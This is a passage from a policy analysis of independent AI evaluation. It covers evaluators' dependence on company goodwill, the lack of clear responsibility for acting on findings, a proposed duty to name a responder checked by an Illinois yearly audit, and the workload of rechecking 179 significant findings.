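*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) traces such problems to independent evaluation's reliance on the goodwill of a few companies. Embedding evaluators inside those companies doesn't remove this dependence. The paper warns that evaluation on the companies' terms could become normal, and that its purpose could narrow to what developers find useful. For example, a company may welcome help finding a hole in a filter but be less interested in hearing that it should delay a release.

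Even a cooperative company may have nobody clearly responsible for acting on a finding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that their safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and clear authority over decisions. A duty to respond would therefore work better if each company had to name the person responsible for responding. The yearly audit in Illinois could check that it has.

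Rechecking the findings looks manageable. The 179 significant findings came from 42 months of reports, or about 51 a year across all developers, so evaluators would have to recheck about one a week. Some rechecks would require access to internal systems, and others would require long tests that are expensive to repeat.
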